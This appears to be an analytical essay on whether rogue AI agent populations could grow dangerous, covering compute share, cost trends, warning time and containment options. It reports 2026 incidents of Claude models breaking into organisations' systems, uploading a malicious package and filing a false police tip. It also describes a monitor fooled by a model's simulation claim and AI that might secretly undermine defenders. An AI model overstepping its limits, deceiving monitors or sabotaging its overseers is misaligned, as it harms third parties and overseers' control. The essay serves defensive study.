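In a 2026 forum discussion, one participant argued for the relative view with the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Someone who had it in 2011, when rival programs could hardly write a sensible paragraph, could probably have become a millionaire with it, but a business built on it now would lose to competitors with far better models. The participant expected rogue agents to have the same problem, because they would compete for computing power with much larger models that companies and governments pay for.

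Another participant thought it unwise to rely on this against future models that are cheap to run and can still break out, copy themselves and steal hardware. Each view seems right for different activities. Agents that sell a service or bid for GPUs need to be better than their competitors, so their relative capability matters. Agents that break into an old, unpatched server only need to be good enough to get in, however capable other models are.

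Suppose a population holds 0.1% of the world's AI computing power, or about 20,000 H100s at the end of 2025. It doubles its supply every year while the world's triples. After three years it has 160,000 H100s, but its share has fallen to 0.03%. At 160 GPUs for every 100 agents, it has grown from 12,500 frontier-class agents to 100,000, yet it has become less important by the relative measure.

Tripling is a realistic rate. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would leave the population with 0.02%. Growth may be slowing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at that rate, the population would keep 0.05%.

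A population's share of the world's strength also depends on whether it is measured in agents or computing power. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A population stuck with old chips might miss much of that improvement. Its share of the world's agents would then fall faster than its share of computing power.

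A share of the world's total is also misleading if countries don't act together. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The remaining 18% averages less than 0.1% per country. A rogue population with 0.1% would have more computing power than most governments could find within their own borders, so its strength relative to those governments would depend on whether the United States or China helped them.

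### Copying the rogue agents' strategy

Christiano's idea that aligned AIs could copy a rogue AI's methods rests on his strategy-stealing assumption. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent one. The humans' influence must be flexible, meaning they can decide later what to do with it, because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

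Suppose unaligned AIs control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the AIs, and each group could do whatever the AIs do. If the AIs make money by trading, for example, the humans' own AIs can make the same trades. By symmetry, each group should end up with about as much influence as the AIs, so humanity should keep about 99% of the total influence. If this is right, a rogue population with a small share stays weak unless it grows faster than everyone else.

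Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to start from, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers alignment failure the most important, because people can't copy a strategy that depends on clever AIs if their own clever AIs won't work for them. People are also fragile in ways that software isn't. An AI could threaten to release a disease, and people couldn't make an equivalent threat in return, though the AI would have other weaknesses, such as its need for electricity.

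Influence also depends on how each side spends its resources. Suppose AIs hold 1% of the world's resources and spend all of it on gaining influence, while humans hold the other 99% and spend nine-tenths of it on living well. Humans then put 9.9% of the world's resources into the contest, and the AIs might end up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. But rather than copy the minority's strategy, the majority can stop the minority directly, as police forces usually try to do.

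Donald Hobson, in a comment on Xu and Shulman's post, objected to comparing resources at all. He rejected the reasoning behind their estimate of the developer's head start because he thought it assumed that an agent's resources are a definite quantity that grows only through slow reinvestment and that a weaker rival can't damage. But a rival can steal a company's money, sabotage its equipment, or leave it nominally in control of something that now serves the rival.

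Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, agreed and pointed to Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque. Within one generation, these three men from the same part of Europe conquered much larger societies with small forces. Kokotajlo thought three such cases were too many to be luck. The history supports Hobson's point that predicting who will win by counting soldiers or money can give a badly wrong answer. But Cortés and Pizarro also had many thousands of local allies, and epidemics weakened their opponents, so their success doesn't show that skill alone can overcome a huge disadvantage.

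The worked example above assumes that the population doubles steadily, and thefts are the clearest problem for that assumption. A theft like the one from Binance in October 2026 could give a population with no money about $2.8 billion to spend. The population's share of the world's strength is still a useful rough guide to how many mistakes each side can survive. Defenders with 3,000 times as much computing power can recover from many thefts, while the thieves may not recover from losing their hardware once.

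### Harms that need a fixed amount

The absolute view owes much to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He imagines what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could not have protected its cities by having more bombs than everyone else. It would have had to stop every person who wanted to use one, and Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed.

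Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it is organised, though he treats this as an open question. He calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition". Police can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people, or a drop in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

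Rogue agents could be dangerous in the same way as the few destructive people Bostrom describes, or could work for them. In either case, their share of the world's strength would matter less than whether they had the means to cause one particular harm.

The number of groups with those means also matters. If ten groups could each cause a disaster and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1%. With 1,000 such groups, it is 63%. Bostrom makes a similar point when he says that a more destructive incident can be harder to cause and still make the world count as vulnerable.

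Absolute thresholds still depend on defenders to some extent. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability closes when people can affordably prevent the damage. They can also close it by limiting access to the means of causing harm, for example by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA rather than selling DNA-making machines to anyone. But these measures have to address the particular harm, so doubling the number of AIs that police fraud won't make up for weak protection against disease.

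### The falling cost of a given capability

A fixed amount of capability is also getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $7.7 million after one year and $0.6 million after two.

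The table applies this to a population that starts with $21 million worth of computing power a year, the guess for a successful newcomer to crime. That is enough to rent about 600 H100s at $3.99 per GPU-hour. In this example, the population's computing power doubles every year, the world's triples, and the rental price stays the same.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
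| Population's computing power (H100s) | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| Share of the world's total | 0.003% | 0.002% | 0.0013% | 0.0009% |
| Cost of the capability | $100 million | $7.7 million | $0.6 million | $46,000 |
| Times a year the population could afford it | 0.2 | 5 | 140 | 3,700 |

The population becomes less dangerous every year by the relative measure, ending with less than a third of its original share, but it crosses the absolute threshold within six months. Even a population that stayed at $21 million a year could afford the capability after about seven months.

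Few real capabilities would become cheaper this quickly. The 13-fold rate comes from benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and it measures the cost of running models, not training them. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, the $100 million capability would cost $21 million after one year and $4.5 million after two.

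A reader of their article pointed out that useful work also involves failed attempts and checking results, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly. That applies to rogue agents too, especially if a failed attempt alerts the police. Equipment may hardly get cheaper. If $40 million of the $100 million paid for equipment, the total could never fall below $40 million, and the population would have to grow to afford it.

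*The Price of Progress* (2025), which gives a more cautious estimate of the trend, finds that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the best models rises 3- to 18-fold. Rogue agents would therefore find it increasingly hard to keep up with the frontier, even as it became easier for them to do what frontier models could do a few years earlier.

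### When both sides invest more

A population whose share of the world's strength stays constant can also become more or less dangerous as everyone grows. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both cases, when the two sides invest more, attackers benefit while investment is low and defenders benefit once it is high enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that this could help explain the effects of AI that scales up abilities people already have.

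A hypothetical software example shows how the balance can reverse. A program has 20 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same percentage of them. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the ones defenders missed.

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws that attackers can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 |
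| 99% | 0.2 |

In every row, the two sides are equally good at finding flaws, so a purely relative measure would not show the difference between the rows. Better AI helps the attackers when both sides are weak, because they find many flaws that the defenders haven't noticed, but when both sides are very good, attackers have hardly any flaws left to use.

It isn't clear where the world was on this curve in late 2026. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared polls from June and September and found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced one, even though much stronger models had come out. This fits the relative view that defenders improve along with attackers. But polls of adults might miss attacks on companies and public services, and these polls came before October, when Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #84*, described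 an unusually high number of serious risks and incidents, many involving AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), also warned that progress in frontier models had changed the risks for all organisations.

### Which measure each view assumes

Ngo's argument that rogue agents would stay marginal is relative, because it depends on the agents falling behind. His comparison with North Korea is also relative, as is Karnofsky's comparison of the number of AIs with the human workforce. Crawley and Tanaka's critical population size partly depends on defenders' strength, although it looks like a fixed number, because it rises when defenders remove more agents.

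Segerie's view is relative in an unusual way. He compares a population's ability to survive with what people are willing to do to remove it, and a population with a tiny share of the world's computing power might pass that test. Yudkowsky and Soares in practice treat superintelligence as a fixed danger, although they expect it to win because it is far more capable than its opponents. They treat it as fixed because they don't think anyone could build a superintelligence with present methods and keep it on humanity's side.

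Kinniment and colleagues worry about copies that work on biological weapons, a danger that doesn't depend on the population's share of the world's strength. The casualty and dollar figures in California's law are fixed amounts in the same way. This helps explain some of their disagreement with Ngo. He could be right that a rogue population would fall ever further behind the leading developers, and they could still be right to worry about what it might do in the meantime.

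### Which of the defenders' AI counts

The relative view depends on an accurate estimate of the defenders' strength, and most of the world's AI isn't used for defence. It writes software, answers customers' questions or recommends videos. At the end of the first worked example, the rest of the world has more than 3,000 times as much computing power as the rogue population. If the rest of the world uses 1% of its computing power for defence, its advantage falls to about 34 to one.

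Defensive work also has to reach the machines it is meant to protect. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, an open-weight model produced working attacks on six versions of a popular web browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from the defenders' own fixes, which had not yet reached users. In the software example, if both sides find 99% of the flaws but users install only half of the fixes in time, attackers can use about ten flaws, compared with 0.2 if users install every fix in time.

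Defenders are worse off using AI they can't trust than leaving it unused, because it weakens the defence and may strengthen the other side. Kokotajlo suggested that a copy of the rogue system still inside the developer's company might refuse to help or quietly undermine the developer's plans. If a tenth of the AI assigned to defence secretly helped the rogue population, the 34-to-one advantage would shrink to seven to one. If half of it did, the rogue side would be slightly ahead.

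Defenders could avoid this by relying on older or simpler models they understand better, if those models are good enough for the job. But the rogue agents would then only have to keep up with the best model the defenders trust, which might be well behind the best one in the world.

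## Whether growth would leave time to notice and act

Defenders whose AI is only second-best could still stop a rogue population if they found it while it was small. The time they would have is

warning time = doubling time × number of doublings left.

The number of doublings left to act in depends on the population's size when people notice it and the size at which it becomes dangerous. If people notice it at 1,000 agents and it becomes dangerous at 1,000,000, it has to double about ten times in between. Both sizes are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

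| Growth of the population | Time from 1,000 to 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|
| Doubles every three days | 30 days |
| Doubles every month | ten months |
| Grows by 10% a month, so doubles about every seven months | six years |

The fastest growth rate is roughly what Anthropic's researchers expected for agents on household devices, and the slowest comes from the earlier examples of agents that rent their hardware. So the agents that give the least warning may also be the weakest, because few household devices can run a capable model.

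Slowing a fast-growing population gives people more time to act than noticing it earlier. If people notice the population when it has 100 agents instead of 1,000, they gain 3.3 doublings, or ten days at the fastest rate in the table. If they make it take twice as long to double, they gain 30 days.

There may be no warning if a population becomes dangerous before it is large enough to notice, as with the dozen agents helping someone make a biological weapon.

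### Why a population might look harmless until late

The table above assumes steady growth, but a population that has only just passed its critical size grows very slowly at first. In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example the critical size is 463. With a loss rate of 10% and a κ of 0.5, their equation gives these times:

| Growth | Periods needed | Time if a period lasts a week |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 1,000 agents | 166 | 3.2 years |
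| 1,000 to 10,000 | 102 | 2 years |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 43 | 10 months |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 28 | 6.5 months |

Someone who watched the first doubling and expected the next ten to be equally slow would predict a million agents in about 32 years. In the model, it takes a little over three years. A real population would probably run short of hardware or attract more attention along the way, so the later rows are the least realistic. The slow start is more plausible. It would be hard to tell apart from no growth, because at 500 agents the population gains an average of half an agent per period, while a single successful attempt adds about 250.

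A new AI model could turn a shrinking population into a growing one. In the same example, 400 agents dwindle to about 342 in a year of weekly attempts. If a better open-weight model then cuts the critical size to about 90, they start growing by 1.8% a week and reach 10,000 in less than two years. Anyone counting agents would see nothing unusual on the day of the release. But release dates are public, so defenders could recheck populations they had dismissed whenever a new model comes out.

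A large theft could let a rogue population skip several doublings. If 1,000 agents stole billions of dollars and managed to rent enough hardware to run 59,000, they would be only about four doublings from a million. At one doubling a month, the warning time would fall from ten months to four.

### Warning signs in ecology

Ecologists have looked for signs that a population is close to a tipping point. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach one, which makes their fluctuations larger and longer. In 2012, Lei Dai and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found this pattern in yeast. Yeast cells cooperate to break down table sugar, so their population can have a critical size, like the AI population in Crawley and Tanaka's model. As the researchers made conditions harsher, the yeast populations fluctuated more, and for longer, before reaching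 the point of collapse.

The yeast was heading for collapse, whereas defenders would be looking for the start of growth. They could still borrow the method of tracking both a population's size and how fast it recovers or declines. If a rogue population shrinks by 4% one month, 2% the next and 1% the month after, the slowing decline is a bad sign, even though the population is still getting smaller.

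Such signs also produce false alarms. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that common warning statistics often wrongly indicated an approaching tipping point in simulated systems that had changed abruptly by chance. For rogue agents, a slower decline might mean only that the police had moved some investigators to other work. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each month has about a 71% chance of producing at least one in two years. A sudden shock, such as a theft or a much better model, can also push a population past its critical size without any gradual change beforehand.

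### Smooth failure can still be fast

The research group EleutherAI built a model in 2026 to study whether people will keep control of advanced AI. It covers AI systems that work on AI development, not escaped agents. The model divides the work of building new AI systems into cooperative and uncooperative work, and the uncooperative work makes later systems harder to oversee. The uncooperative share starts at 5%. It grows because developers create some uncooperative behaviour by accident and because uncooperative systems pass their tendencies on. People and cooperative AIs reduce it by finding and fixing problems.

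Under EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share levels off at about 25%, well above the 10% that the group treats as high risk. Other plausible estimates keep it below 10% or lead to a complete takeover. Among the simulated futures that end above 20%, the typical one passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI starts to contribute as much to AI development as humans do. The fastest quarter take less than five months, and the slowest quarter take more than three years. EleutherAI describes failure as "generally smooth, but not necessarily slow".

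The smoothness comes partly from EleutherAI's choice to keep government policy and most of the rates constant in the model, so it is weak evidence that a rogue population would grow smoothly. The group's finding about warning signs seems more relevant. In the model, observed misbehaviour usually rises with the true amount, but every safe path has a dangerous one that looks almost the same. Defenders counting rogue agents would have a similar problem, because they could count only the ones they found. If they found 20% of 1,000 agents one month and 10% of 2,000 a few months later, they would count 200 both times.

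### How long it has taken to notice

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs because OpenAI had just disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Within a day or so, it found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed. The search missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that it had then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

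Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases. For example, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around a fee to reach data. In another case, a Claude model was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, already labelled as spam.

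None of these agents was multiplying, and people might have noticed sooner if the agents had done more harm. But a population that doubled every three days would double 27 times in 81 days, turning one agent into more than 100 million. It would have run out of hardware and stopped growing long before the police heard about it.

Targets sometimes noticed sooner than developers. Hugging Face suspected that the attack on it was unusual and reported it to the FBI, according to The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). It locked the agents out six days before OpenAI realised that anything was wrong. When a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had run it.

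Developers are now trying to shorten these delays. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, blamed the incidents on "extremely lax" security in the test environments (quoted in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026)). If he is right, ordinary security work should help a lot. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has built to block attempts to escape a test and alert a human. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the known break-ins, the live monitors caught them reliably. But a monitor that checks the model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI case, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was a simulation.

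These tools monitor a developer's own systems. If rogue agents ran an open-weight model on rented machines, no developer would have records of their activity to search, and the cloud provider might notice nothing unusual as long as they paid on time.

### From noticing to acting

People who notice strange activity still have to work out what is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the research organisation RAND ran with current and former American officials and policy analysts. The participants played the president's top security advisers after a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first they didn't know who was responsible. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so if they had wrongly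 blamed China, they would have lost the partner they needed most against the AI.

In the exercise, the participants learned after a week that AI agents had carried out the attack. The organisers chose that interval, so it isn't evidence of how long identification would take. But a population that doubled every three days would grow fivefold in a week. The participants thought the US government had little ability to shut down the affected machines, many of which belonged to private companies.

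*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines drastic measures that the United States might take quickly and alone, but finds that most would need a great deal of help. The table adds two ordinary measures for comparison.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel accounts and API keys | AI companies and cloud providers | They have to know which ones |
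| Seize servers | Police and courts in each country | Warrants and requests to other countries take time |
| Withdraw the main internet routes | Nearly all the largest network operators, many of them outside the United States | Capable agents might set up other routes |
| Switch off the servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | 12 organisations based in four countries | Stored copies would keep most names working for about a day, and agents could use the numbers directly |
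| Disconnect internet exchanges and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Traffic could take other paths, including satellites |
| Explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics | One government | Other nuclear powers might think it was an attack on them |

The nuclear option needs the fewest people to agree, but is the most destructive. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong electromagnetic pulse, and the walls of data centres might protect much of the hardware inside. Shutting down the internet would only contain the agents, and people would then have to remove them without the internet. He also considers releasing AI tools that would hunt rogue agents or use up the computing power they need. Such tools don't exist yet, and they might also escape control.

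Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, which is a strong reason to act before they are the only ones left. But he considered only an AI that already threatened the survival of the government, and he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Local measures would probably be more useful against a few thousand agents on rented GPUs than anything in the last four rows of the table.

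Suppose governments take one week to identify a population of 1,000 agents, three weeks to agree on a response and four weeks to carry it out. If the population doubles every month, it has about 3,600 agents at the end of those eight weeks. If it doubles every three days, it passes a million two days after the governments agree, when they have only just started to respond. These delays are invented and may be too short, since in the earlier exercise in Washington, a shutdown that governments had already agreed on took a few months.

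Preparation could shorten the middle step. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that improvising a response to an AI crisis would probably take too long, and that countries should have draft commitments ready so that they don't have to negotiate a treaty first. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) advises developers to prepare containment measures they can use quickly.

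Some measures make sense before anyone knows who is responsible. Participants in RAND's exercises named several, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of power and water systems. Closing suspicious cloud accounts is another. If steps like these removed 15% of the agents every day, a population that would otherwise double every three days would take about 100 days to grow from 1,000 to a million, instead of 30. These steps would also do less harm in a false alarm than more drastic ones. Closing the wrong accounts would anger some customers, but shutting down the internet by mistake would be a disaster in itself.
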